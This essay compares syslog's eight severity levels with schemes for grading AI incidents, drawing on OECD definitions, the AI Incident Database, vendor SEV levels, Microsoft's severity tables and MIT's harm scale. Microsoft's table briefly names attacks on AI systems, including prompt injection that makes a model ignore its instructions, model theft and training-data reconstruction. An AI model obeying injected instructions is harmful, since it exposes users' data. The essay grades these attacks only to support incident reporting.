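# Syslog's Eight Severity Levels and the Grading of AI Incidents

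## Syslog's levels and what counts as an AI incident

Syslog is the standard format and protocol that programs and devices use to send log messages to a common store. Each message is a short record of an event, such as a disk filling up, a user mistyping a password or a scheduled job finishing. It carries a severity level, a number from 0 to 7 that ranks how serious the event is. Programmers have used these levels since the 1980s, and syslog is still the usual way of logging on Unix-like systems and on network equipment such as routers.

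AI incidents, which are roughly events in which an AI system leads to harm, have no such common scale. With one, a regulator or researcher could sort reports from different companies without reading each in full, as people who run computer networks can do with syslog messages. But syslog also shows a weakness such a scale can have, because its specification makes the numbers compulsory but leaves their meaning almost entirely to whoever writes the program.

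### Senders and collectors

Eric Allman invented syslog as part of Sendmail, a mail program, and other developers soon adopted it. For about two decades it had no authoritative specification. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, then issued two documents. *The BSD syslog Protocol* (Lonvick, 2001) described how existing programs behaved. *The Syslog Protocol* (Gerhards, 2009) replaced that description with a formal standard, which engineers know by its serial number, RFC 5424.

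As software grew more complex, Lonvick explains, operations staff needed a quick way to tell a notice of trouble from a routine status report, and nobody who ran many machines had time to visit each one and read its log. Programmers therefore sorted their messages into a few broad categories, and operators wrote rules to show severe messages on the console at once, put the rest in a file for later, and forward anything from the mail system to another machine.

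The originator is the program that writes and grades a message. The collector is the machine that gathers messages from many programs, and relays may pass messages between the two. Usually many originators send messages to a few collectors. An originator can be as simple as a printer with no disk, in which case the collector may hold the only record that something went wrong.

Syslog messages travel only from sender to collector. The collector sends no acknowledgement and has no way to request an explanation through the protocol. If a message arrives graded "critical", the collector has only that grade and the message text. A programmer typically chooses the grade while writing the code, before the event occurs and without knowing whether the program will run on a student's laptop or in a bank.

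### The eight levels

The lowest number is the most severe. The first three columns below follow Gerhards's table, and the last sorts the descriptions by subject.

| Number | Name | Description in the standard | What the description is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Emergency | system is unusable | the state of the system |
| 1 | Alert | action must be taken immediately | the response it calls for |
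| 2 | Critical | critical conditions | a state, but the wording only repeats the name |
| 3 | Error | error conditions | the same |
| 4 | Warning | warning conditions | the same |
| 5 | Notice | normal but significant condition | a state, plus a judgement that it matters |
| 6 | Informational | informational messages | a kind of message |
| 7 | Debug | debug-level messages | a kind of message, for people fixing software |

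Syslog's severity levels are ordinal, which means they rank events by severity but don't measure how much worse one level is than another. Level 2 is worse than level 4, but that doesn't mean it is twice as bad.

The severity level does not travel alone. Each message also has a facility, a code from 0 to 23 for the kind of program that produced it: 0 for the kernel (the core of the operating system), 2 for mail, 4 for security, and 16 to 23 for whatever a site wants to use them for. The originator packs both into one number, the Priority value:

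Priority = facility × 8 + severity

A message from facility 20 at level 5, Notice, therefore has a Priority of 20 × 8 + 5 = 165, and the message opens with 165 between angle brackets. The collector divides 165 by 8 to recover the facility, 20, and the severity, which is the remainder, 5. Since severity never exceeds 7, each combination of facility and severity has a different Priority, and the possible values run from 0 to 191.

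The name "Priority" is misleading. A debugging message from the kernel has a Priority of 7 and an emergency in the mail system has a Priority of 16, so anyone who sorted messages by this number, lowest first, would read the debugging message before the emergency. The number does not speed up delivery either. Lonvick points out that important messages get no precedence over routine ones unless the operators arrange it themselves.

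A severity level doesn't reflect where or when an event happened, as a sample message in RFC 5424 shows. The message records a user's failed attempt to switch to the administrator's account, and its Priority is 34, which means facility 4 (security) at level 2 (Critical). It would have the same Priority on a home computer, where the failure is probably a typing mistake, as on a bank's server at three in the morning, where it could be the start of a break-in.

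### What the standard promises about meaning

In section 6.2.1 of RFC 5424, Gerhards describes the facility and severity values as "not normative but often used" and provides the tables for information only. "Normative" means binding. A program that conforms to the standard must send a severity level from 0 to 7, but it does not have to mean anything in particular by the number.

In Appendix A.3, which implementers are free to ignore, Gerhards advises them to try to pick the most appropriate level. They should reserve 7 for messages that help with debugging or testing, and 0 for messages of very high importance, such as reports of a serious hardware failure or an imminent power failure. However, an administrator may configure a program to use 0 and 7 for other purposes. Gerhards also warns that severities are "very subjective", so the machines that forward or gather messages should not rely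 on every originator using the levels in the same way.

Keeni (2009) is blunter in *Textual Conventions for Syslog Management*, a companion standard from the same month. He makes the pairing of names and numbers binding for network management software, so that 2 always goes with "crit", but in the next paragraph he calls the label "often semantically meaningless", because strict criteria for each level would be impractical to write and originators have always used their own. He does not seem to consider this a serious problem. In his example, a program logs messages as "crit" on some subjective basis, and the operator can still configure syslog to forward them.

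In the slightly more hopeful 2001 document, Lonvick left developers and vendors free to define the values and their meaning, but expected them to use the same values for similar events, even on very different devices. Later evidence gives that hope little support. Gerhards reports that research into existing implementations, done while preparing the 2009 standard, found very little that they had in common. The only thing they all agreed on was that a message begins with the Priority number, and no one could assume that the number meant the same thing in each implementation.

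RFC 5424 lets an originator report whether its clock is synchronised with a reliable source and by how many microseconds it may be off, but none of the extra fields it registers describes how reliable a severity value is. A vendor can define a private field for this, but a collector would have to be set up in advance to interpret it. *Alarms in Syslog*, published by Chisholm and Gerhards later in 2009, maps the severity scale that the International Telecommunication Union uses for equipment alarms onto syslog's fields. Two programmers could still choose different labels for the same fault, because the mapping only shows which labels on the two scales correspond.

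Readers often attribute to RFC 5424 an online encyclopedia's claim that every level except Emergency and Debug is relative to the application. The usual example is a system whose purpose is to update customers' account balances. A failure in the last step of an update deserves an Alert, while a failure to display a customer's ZIP code is an Error or even just a Warning. This is a sensible enough account of how programmers think, but it differs from the standard in substance. RFC 5424 lets administrators redefine Emergency and Debug too, and its warning applies to severities in general. It tells collectors not to assume agreement about severities, but never states that a level *ought* to depend on the application's purpose.

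Besides depending on subjective judgement, the levels don't form a single scale, as the last column of the table suggests. Emergency describes a state of the system, Alert describes what somebody has to do, and Debug is mostly about who will want to read the message. Suppose a test server crashes on a Sunday and nobody needs it before Monday. Under the standard's wording it gets a 0 because the system is unusable, even though no one must act immediately. A working payment server whose disk will be full in ten minutes gets a 1, the less severe level, even though someone must act right now. A collector that sorts messages by level would therefore put the less urgent problem first, even if the programmers of both systems had followed the table exactly.

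### What counts as an AI incident

Anyone grading AI incidents must also decide what belongs on the scale, and there is no settled view on that. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), Perset and Aranda called "AI incident" an "emerging term". They wrote for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that drafts common policy standards for its member countries. They define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury or damage to health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition covers deliberate misuse, and it can also cover harm that occurs before any broad release, such as when a developer infringes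 copyright by training a model on somebody else's material.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI harms, uses a different threshold. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played a part. The definition includes "alleged" because the archive records what public sources report without ruling on whether it is true. Editors decide whether the AI system played enough of a part by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

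The larger difference is over near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Perset and Aranda put them in a separate category, the AI hazard, which covers events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Atherton and McGregor treat "near harm" as an incident, but only if something outside the system prevented the harm. In their example, a robot behaving dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, it usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. The first case is therefore an incident for the database and a hazard for the OECD. The database normally wouldn't count the second case at all, but it is arguably still a hazard for the OECD, whose clarification covers any event that could have led to an incident and makes no exception for safeguards.

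Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the main definitions of an AI incident in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. They found that most policy-oriented definitions require harm to have occurred, while broader ones include events that only might have caused it. Laws tend to define narrower classes, such as the "serious incident", which trigger duties to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the "level of risk materialization", or how far a danger has progressed toward actual harm, among seven dimensions along which reporting systems differ. Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model counts as one incident or many.

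### Deployment context

Deployment context is where and how an AI system is used: its task, its users, what it can act on, and what checks are in place. It often determines whether there is an incident to grade at all. Atherton and McGregor normally treat a chatbot's wrong answer as just a product error if nobody relies on it. They also exclude hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) that never get beyond private drafting. But if a legal drafting tool invents a precedent and a lawyer files it in court, they count that as an incident, although the same text in a discarded draft would not be one.

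For the same reason, the database defines the "system" as the model together with its interface, tools, operators and surrounding workflow. Two chatbots may run on the same model, but an attacker could do far more damage with one that can change an account's login details than with one that can only talk.

Programmers who use syslog face a mild version of this problem, since a failed login can be more serious at a bank than at home. The differences are larger for AI models, because a single general-purpose model can serve as a homework helper, a coding agent and a triage assistant.

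### Severity, likelihood, urgency and priority

People often conflate four ideas when they discuss how serious an incident is, and syslog's table shows what happens when one number is used for several of them.

Severity is how bad the harm is, or how bad it would be. Likelihood is the chance that it happens. Perset and Aranda follow common practice in treating risk as a function of the two, and illustrate it with a chemical plant, where the risk of an explosion is greater if many people live nearby. The neighbours make an explosion more harmful, not more likely, so the surroundings affect risk through severity, which a fixed scale is meant to hold steady. Likelihood no longer matters once harm has happened, but it does matter for a near miss, because the grader has to judge how close the event came to causing harm.

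Urgency is how soon somebody has to act, and priority is the order in which a responder with limited time deals with things. Severity determines neither. Suppose a company learns of two events on the same morning. A year ago, its medical chatbot gave advice that contributed to a patient's death, and the company has since withdrawn the product. Meanwhile, an attacker is talking its support chatbot into handing over customers' accounts, one every few minutes. The death is far more severe, but the account thefts are more urgent, and any sensible responder would stop them first. If the company's form has a single box for a grade from 0 to 7, one employee will use it to grade harm and another to grade urgency, and readers won't be able to tell which was meant.

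The severity field in the OECD's reporting form combines how bad a harm is with whether it has happened yet. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 fields, of which seven are compulsory. Severity is one of the seven, and its options are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster, and "other". The form does not settle whether a serious hazard that could plausibly have killed people but did not is worse than an ordinary incident in which somebody lost a modest amount of money. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. By that wording, the same failure could be a disaster in a small town but not in a capital city.

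The fields that describe deployment context are mostly optional. They include the industry, the business function, the system's level of autonomy, and the breadth of deployment, from a pilot project to use across many countries. A conscientious submitter will cover these in the compulsory free-text description, but a valid report can contain a severity grade and almost nothing about the setting needed to interpret it. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier OECD paper, where Perset and Aranda call the seriousness of an AI incident "highly context-dependent", add that each jurisdiction may define it differently, and leave the method of assessing it for further discussion. Appendix A.3 of RFC 5424 gave a similar caution fifteen years earlier, about a scale that did not include deaths.

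In syslog's terms, a company or user that files a report is the originator, and a regulator or public database that gathers reports is the collector. Loose definitions are a bigger problem for AI incidents than for syslog, where they suffice largely because the same people often run both ends. The administrators Lonvick describes write the forwarding rules on the sending devices, so they know what sort of message will reach their collectors. If one program marks every message critical, an operator can change a line in a configuration file. A regulator has no such direct control over how an AI company grades incidents, and cannot look up what the company's staff meant by a grade.

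Sidhu and colleagues note that AI incidents have no standard classification, and think this may limit how far anyone can compare triage, the first sorting of incidents by seriousness, across providers, sectors and countries. For example, a collector might receive one report marked "critical" from a company that runs a tutoring app and another marked "critical" from a company whose agents operate a power grid, and might not be able to compare the two grades.

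## The view that each deployment should define its own levels

Many people who run software grade incidents so that whoever is on duty knows whether to respond immediately, not to compare them with other people's. They would not mind that a tutoring app's "critical" can't be compared with a power grid's. On this view, a severity level should be defined locally, in terms of one system's purpose, as in "critical for this application". A regulator who wants to compare companies should look at something else.

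### Why the people who run a system should grade it

Whoever runs a system knows what it is for, and outsiders often don't. In *Incident response for AI* (2026), a guide for security teams, Microsoft points out that wrong medical information and wrong trivia differ in severity even when the same model produces both. The customer knows which of the two its product provides and whether, for example, a pharmacist reads every order before it takes effect, but the company that trained the model may not.

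Outsiders have the same trouble with log messages. In *Which Log Level Should Developers Choose for a New Logging Statement?*, Li, Shang and Hassan (2016) consider it hard, if not impossible, to judge whether a log level is correct, because different projects need different things from their logs. In their study, they therefore called a level appropriate if it matched the project's usual practice.

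Local definitions also make sense if a grade is meant to tell people how fast to act. In IG's *Logging levels*, a developer at a trading firm describes repeatedly having to ask colleagues why they wanted to wake someone at night for a particular error. The developer replaced the usual levels with commands named after the response they would cause, including "wakeMeInTheMiddleOfTheNight". Colleagues laughed, but they took more care before using it, and new team members needed no explanation. This is one team's experience, reported by the person who had the idea. It does show that such a grade can depend on local staffing, since a company with a night shift would not need to wake anyone.

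### The same wrong dose in three products

Suppose three products run on the same model. Somebody asks for the usual adult dose of a drug, the model invents a figure ten times too high, and all three products show the same sentence.

In a hospital ordering tool, the wrong dose goes into a draft prescription, and the patient could die if the doctor signs it and the pharmacist misses the error. In a tutor for pharmacy exams, a student memorises the wrong dose and perhaps loses a mark. A textbook or a supervisor will probably correct her before she handles a real prescription. In an app for writing novels, a fictional nurse measures out the dose, and no real person takes it.

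The hospital would want someone to switch the feature off within minutes. The tutoring company might fix the error that week, and the staff of the novel-writing app would probably never hear of it. It seems odd to insist that all three give the event the same grade. From cases like this, a defender of local definitions can build an argument against any shared scale:

1. The harm an error does depends on the deployment.
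2. A severity grade should track harm.
3. So the same error earns different grades in different deployments.
4. Grades that differ by deployment cannot be compared.

If all of this is right, no scale can compare AI incidents across deployments. The first premise is hard to deny after the three products, and the second is close to what most people mean by severity. Step 3 follows from them. **Premise 4 is the disputed one.**

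It is disputed because "differ by deployment" can mean that the grades differ or that the measures behind them differ. A river may be two metres deep at one bridge and six at the next, but anyone can compare the depths because both are in metres. If all three companies graded the wrong dose by how badly it hurt somebody, their grades would differ but would also be easy to compare. Premise 4 is only plausible if the companies also use different measures, and nothing in steps 1 to 3 shows that they must.

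A defender of local definitions therefore needs a separate reason for using different scales. The best available reason is urgency, because how fast a company has to act depends on its staff, opening hours and backup systems, which outsiders can't see. But urgency is different from harm, so the defender has to replace premise 2 with the premise that a grade should track how fast these particular people need to act. The revised argument supports premise 4 much better, but the grade no longer measures how bad an incident was, which is what a regulator or researcher wanted to know.

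### SEV levels

Software companies already define their own levels. They commonly grade outages and other faults by SEV levels, short for "severity", where a lower number means a more severe fault. Rootly, which sells incident-management software, tells its customers that no universal standard exists for these levels and that every organisation adjusts the definitions. Datadog, another vendor, lets customers rewrite the description of every level and choose whether the worst is SEV-0 or SEV-1.

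The same severity label can mean very different things in different schemes. In PagerDuty's *Severity Levels*, a SEV-3 is a problem such as a partial loss of functionality, or a service with no backup left that one more failure would take down. It triggers an urgent page to the team responsible, who must make it their top priority. In Atlassian's *Understanding incident severity levels*, a SEV 3 is a minor inconvenience to customers, and staff can deal with it during working hours. Neither company has made a mistake. Atlassian also prints schemes with four and five levels next to its own three-level one. A SEV 4 is an irritating support request in the four-level scheme, but a fault that makes the product less usable, such as slow loading, in the five-level one.

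Atlassian advises companies defining their levels to consider the size of the technical team, the on-call schedule, how often incidents happen and when the service is busy, as well as impact. It asks whether a complete failure at 3 a.m. should have the same level as one at peak hours if the app serves only one time zone. One could answer no and still be measuring harm, because fewer people use the app at night. Team size, however, affects how a company should divide up its work, but a small team doesn't leave customers worse off.

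Atlassian also separates severity from priority, by which it means urgency, and relies mainly on priority because it is more useful for deciding what to do. This weakens the urgency argument for letting each deployment define its own levels. If staff already use a second label to decide how fast to act, a company could define priority however it likes and still use a definition of severity that outsiders understand.

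People struggle to apply severity levels even within one company. PagerDuty tells responders who can't decide between two levels to assume the worse one and leave the debate for the review afterwards. This is sensible during an emergency, but a company that follows the rule and never corrects its grades will report higher severities than a company with the same faults and no such rule. Ruppe (2024) asks engineers whether they know the difference between their own severity levels, in the abstract of the conference talk *What Is Incident Severity, but a Lie Agreed Upon?*

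Most of these definitions also assume that in a serious failure, something stops working. Nothing stops working in the hospital example, where the tool is online, responds quickly and puts the dose in the right box. Of PagerDuty's criteria for its two highest levels, about the only one that fits is a catch-all for anything an employee thinks needs an incident response. *The AI Incident Severity Taxonomy*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, makes a similar complaint, using the example of a legal research assistant whose three invented citations ended up in a court filing. The post offers an engineer's opinion rather than data, but the definitions themselves show the mismatch. Companies that deploy AI will have to write new definitions, and if each does so alone, the results will probably vary at least as much as SEV levels do.

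### Microsoft's three tables

Microsoft publishes separate severity tables for Windows, for its online services and for its AI systems. All three use the words Critical, Important, Moderate and Low, but the criteria differ. The tables grade vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, so they mostly concern possible harm rather than harm that has happened.

In the Windows table, Microsoft grades flaws mainly by what an attacker gains and how much the victim has to do for the attack to work. It grades servers and personal computers separately. If an anonymous attacker can knock out a web server for a minute with a few packets of data, the flaw is Important. If opening a picture on a personal computer crashes the photo viewer and the user has to restart the viewer, the flaw is Low. For online services, Microsoft grades flaws by the sensitivity of the data an attacker could reach,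 from Highly Confidential (such as payment data) to Public.

The table for AI systems mixes these approaches. Microsoft's staff had been working on the problem for some time: Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote an AI supplement to the company's older criteria, describing threats such as data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model's training data. The current table from Microsoft includes these rows:

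| Flaw | Circumstances | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection: text from an untrusted source makes the model ignore its instructions | The attacker can steal another user's data or act on that user's behalf, and the user doesn't have to do anything | Critical |
| Prompt injection | The same, but the user has to click at least once | Important |
| Model theft: an attacker copies a model by studying its answers | Microsoft classes the model as Highly Confidential or Confidential | Critical |
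| Model theft | Microsoft classes the model as General, meaning internal but less sensitive | Important |
| Model theft | The model is public | Low |
| Training data reconstruction: an attacker recovers individual records from the training data | The data is Highly Confidential or Confidential | Important |

The rows on model theft are local definitions in a strict sense. The same technique used on two equally capable models can be Critical or Low, depending on how the owner classifies each model. That is reasonable, since nobody loses much when an attacker copies a model that anyone can download.

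Microsoft's tables can give different grades to flaws that expose the same kind of data. Microsoft lists customer data as Highly Confidential. If a missing access control in an online service exposes another customer's sensitive data, the flaw is Critical. If an attacker recovers the same kind of data from a model's training set, the flaw is Important, one level lower. The difference may be justified, because Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, and reconstructing records from a model is usually harder than exploiting a missing access control. But a reader who saw only the two grades could not tell whether they differed because of the harm, the difficulty of the attack or the habits of the people who wrote the tables.

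Microsoft does not grade the severity of harmful content, such as hate speech or instructions for making weapons. Staff only decide whether a report is in scope for investigation. Microsoft explains that "context matters" and lists factors such as the depth of the model's response and whether the information was already available. The invented drug dose might not fit any listed category. The nearest is false information, but its definition requires an intent to deceive, which nobody in the example had. Microsoft notes that its list is incomplete.

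The system still works for Microsoft, largely because the same organisation wrote the tables and acts on the grades. The company bases all three tables on the ratings in its security advisories, and it promises in the online services table to put Critical and Important flaws first. Staff who see "Critical" know roughly what to do, even if they don't know which criteria led to that grade. Outsiders who counted Microsoft's Critical flaws would learn how many problems the company considered most pressing, but much less about how much harm its products could have done.

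### How developers choose log levels and change them

The case for local definitions assumes that people close to a system grade it well. Studies of log levels partly test this assumption, because developers choose the levels themselves and public code repositories record every change.

Yuan, Park and Zhou (2012), in *Characterizing Logging Practices in Open-Source Software*, examined the histories of four widely used programs, including the Apache web server and the PostgreSQL database. They found 9,076 afterthoughts, meaning changes to log messages that did not simply follow from changes to the surrounding code. About a quarter of these, 2,389, changed the level. In 72% of the level changes, the old or new level marked an error, and Yuan and colleagues interpret these changes as developers changing their minds about how critical the event was. Squid, another of the programs, had ten levels,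 and according to a comment in its code, levels 2 to 8 "are still being discussed amongst the developers".

Li and colleagues followed 16,818 log messages in four other projects and found that developers later changed the level of only 491, or 2.9%. This is compatible with the result from Yuan and colleagues, who counted changes rather than messages. Most levels stay as first set, though perhaps only because nobody looked at them again. Developers who do reconsider a level can find the choice hard. One message in Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, began as an error. Developers lowered it to a warning because the program receiving the error might be able to handle it, and then to debug after a discussion among eight people.

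*From description to prescription* (Mendes, Vasconcellos and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain such changes. It compares 395 releases of Hadoop and two related systems, HBase and Kafka, and identifies 2,228 changes of level. About 60% lowered the severity, 34% raised it, and the rest only swapped one name for an equivalent one. In the 119 linked discussions where developers explained their reasons, the most common was that the system was producing too many messages. One Kafka message appeared about 50,000 times per second in each thread, so developers lowered it from info to debug.

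Some of the other reasons had little to do with the event itself. Hadoop developers decided to keep one message at the info level while the system was new, and perhaps lower it once the software was stable. In another case, someone who ran Hadoop's file system wanted messages marked as errors only if a person could act on them. A developer replied that the message under discussion should be at least a warning, because the fault could make directories exceed their storage limits. They agreed on a warning.

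These people knew their systems well, and their decisions were mostly sensible. But they were often managing disk space and the reader's attention, and severity was only a rough guide to either. Their habits would also work badly for grading AI incidents. Lowering the level of a frequent message makes sense if the aim is a readable log. But a hospital tool that invents a dose a thousand times a day is more dangerous than one that does it once, so its errors should not be graded as milder because they are frequent.

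### What pooling and mapping do to local grades

Rootly gives the example of a manager who reports three SEV1s this quarter, down from seven. It notes that this comparison is meaningful only if SEV1 means the same thing every time. This consistency is hard to maintain within one company, and harder when grades from several companies are pooled.

Li and colleagues found that projects use the same levels very differently. In Directory Server, a program that stores user accounts and similar records, developers marked 33% of new log messages as errors, compared with 14% in Hadoop. These percentages count messages in the code, not events, so they don't show which program fails more often. Li and colleagues suggest that the projects may use logs for different purposes, or that developers may lack common guidelines. Someone who had only the pooled levels couldn't tell which explanation was right.

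They also tested whether one project's levels can be predicted from another's. They built a statistical model that suggests a new message's level from features such as its wording and the code around it, and evaluated it with AUC and the Brier score. AUC measures how well the model tells levels apart, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. The Brier score measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the levels developers chose, so lower is better, and random guessing scores 0.80 to 0.83.

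| How Li and colleagues trained the model | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| On the same project | 0.75 to 0.81 | 0.44 to 0.66 |
| On the other three projects | 0.71 to 0.80 | 0.57 to 0.77 |

The AUC barely fell, but the Brier score got clearly worse. For Hadoop it reached 0.77, not much better than guessing. The projects may largely agree on which kinds of event are worse than others but differ on where one level ends and the next begins. Li and colleagues recommend building a separate model for each project.

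Mendes and Petrillo (2021), in *Log severity levels matter*, found similar evidence when they compared 40 logging libraries, the tools that programmers use to write logs. The libraries used 19 names for levels, and almost all of them put the names they shared in the same order. The definitions were much less consistent, and many only used adjectives such as "severe" or "very severe". Fatal was the top level in 48% of the libraries, but in 19% the scale stopped at Error. Programmers on a popular question-and-answer site also gave contradictory advice. One recommended marking an event as an error if you would want to be woken at 2 a.m. for it. Another wrote that an error should notify the administrator, who "doesn't need to be dragged out of bed".

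One remedy is to translate between scales, as Chisholm and Gerhards did for equipment alarms and syslog. Their mapping turns a "critical" alarm into an Alert in syslog and a "major" alarm into Critical, so matching levels by name would have given the wrong result. OpenTelemetry, a newer open standard for data about how software is running, numbers severity from 1 to 24, in six groups of four that run from Trace to Fatal. This leaves room for scales with many levels, and a separate field can keep the original label. Mendes and Petrillo instead merged their 19 names into six levels, but they did not test the result on real log entries.

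A good mapping preserves order, though it may not preserve every distinction. If one system ranks a disk failure above a slow response, the translated grades will normally do the same, and an operator can set one rule for messages from both systems. When Hadoop's developers moved to a logging library with no Fatal level, messages that had been Fatal became errors. Mendes and colleagues counted these changes as reductions in severity, even though the events were no less serious than before. PHP, a programming language for websites, gives Error, Critical and Alert the same number when it runs on Windows, so a recipient cannot tell from the number which of the three the programmer chose.

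A mapping between two deployments' scales cannot resolve a disagreement about what the levels mean. Suppose the company behind the pharmacy-exam tutor grades the invented dose as critical, because accurate answers are all it sells. The hospital grades the same dose as a warning, because its pharmacists catch errors like this most weeks. Each has followed its own definitions, but a mapping that matches critical with critical and warning with warning will rank the student's wrong answer above the patient's prescription. To correct the order, somebody would have to know what each organization meant by its levels and what each product was for, but the OECD's reporting form makes most of the fields about deployment optional.

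## The view that one set of definitions should hold everywhere

The pharmacy tutor's "critical" outranked the hospital's "warning" because each company defined those words differently. People who favour fixed definitions want each level to stand for the same outside measure, such as deaths or money lost, whoever runs the system and whatever it is for.

### Context can change a grade without defining the level

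Someone who holds this view can accept the first three steps of the argument against shared scales. She only has to reject premise 4, that nobody can compare grades which differ by deployment.

Temperature varies from place to place, but a degree is the same everywhere, so readings from different places can be compared. The meaning of "hot" depends on where the word is used. A day that people in Reykjavik call hot would seem cool in Delhi, so a stranger who hears only the word learns little about the temperature.

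Let e be an error, c the deployment context and h(e, c) the resulting harm. A fixed scale gives the grade L(h(e, c)), where L is a single rule for turning harm into a level. A local scale gives L_c(h(e, c)), with a different rule for each deployment. Context affects the harm in both formulas, but it changes the rule only in the second. Two incidents with the same grade on a fixed scale therefore did harm in the same range, even if one happened in a hospital and the other in a warehouse.

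One set of definitions can give the same failure different levels in different sectors, so those differences don't require local definitions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that "the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another". They asked 272 experts to judge AI risks on a fixed scale, where catastrophic physical harm means more than a million deaths in any sector. On that scale, a patient's death from the invented dose is level 3 out of 5 and the student's lost mark is level 1, so a regulator knows which report to read first.

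This also answers part of the argument that insiders should do the grading. The hospital knows what happened to the patient, and nobody can grade the incident without knowing that. But this knowledge doesn't give the hospital any special claim to decide what level 3 means.

Fixed definitions would also help people who combine records from different places. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared the fields of two public incident databases and found that they were incompatible and that neither had a severity field. They propose a standard set of fields that includes one. But in their four severity levels, which are for telecommunications, energy and similar infrastructure, what counts as the top level can still depend on the size of the system. Their examples of that level are "major nationwide outages"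 and "complete system failures", so a complete failure of a village's network would seem to qualify, as would an outage across India.

The case for fixed definitions is weaker where the outside measure is only a proxy for harm. A scam that takes $9,000 from a bank and one that takes $9,000 from a pensioner get the same grade for financial loss, though the pensioner may have to sell her home. The dollar amount leaves out some of the context, because how bad a loss is depends on who bears it. This objection applies much less to deaths than to dollar losses. The argument also depends on having an outcome to measure, and a near miss doesn't have one.

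### How the MIT scale came about

The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies fixed levels to real cases. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers about 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a large language model to grade them.

The scale grew out of work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's annotators at first gave each incident a single overall grade, from Negligible to Critical. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, "Severe" covers incidents that killed or gravely injured a few people, incidents that significantly disrupted financial, social or political interests across a region or country, and incidents that *nearly* did either. A reader who saw only the grade couldn't tell whether anyone had died or lost money, or whether the harm had only nearly happened.

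CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* (2023) later separated tangible harm, which other people can observe and verify, from intangible harm. The five tangible categories are harm to physical health or safety, financial loss, and damage to property, to infrastructure and to the environment. The five intangible categories are detrimental content, differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and infringement of privacy. Annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred at all. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some might call that an inconvenience, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered distress.

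The 2023 framework had no severity levels, which CSET left for future work. Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, supplied some. In his method, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), a language model first summarises the reports of an incident and lists the harms in each of the ten categories. A second request to the model then grades each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to misgrading. Even so, spot checks suggested that the model's grades differed from a human's by one or two points for about a fifth of incidents.

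The scale originally ran from 0 to 10. In June 2025 the AI Incident Tracker (2025) switched to five levels, from 1 to 5, to remove ambiguities and make grading more consistent. The current version, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, still has five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic. It has thirteen harm categories, including new ones for psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each incident gets a grade in every category, and Negligible includes incidents with no reported harm of that type.

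The tracker can compare deployments that have almost nothing in common. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) prints a few rows of the tracker's data. A 2018 incident that harmed airline passengers and crew is rated 4 for direct physical harm, and another from the same year that harmed warehouse workers is rated 2. Readers can tell which was worse without knowing how an airline or a warehouse grades its own faults.

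### The anchors in the Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues used a ten-category version of the scale in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. The experts considered 24 risks, such as AI-enabled weapons and false information. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 points among the five levels to show how likely each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030. MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, published the anchors, which are the descriptions that fix each level. Four of the ten categories appear here in shortened form:

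| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None to minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
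| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state | Global democratic collapse |

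CSET gives two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, as an example of AI harm. The crashes are level 4 by these anchors.

When forecasters publish their definitions, readers can tell whether they disagree about a risk or mean different things by "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues found that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. Earlier forecasting tournaments gave far lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. But one of those tournaments set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths rather than one million, so the two groups were partly answering different questions.

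The anchors have two defects that better drafting would fix. A loss of $50 billion belongs to no level, because level 4 stops at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion. "Casualties" often includes the injured, so a crash that seriously injures sixty people and kills nobody could be level 2 or level 3.

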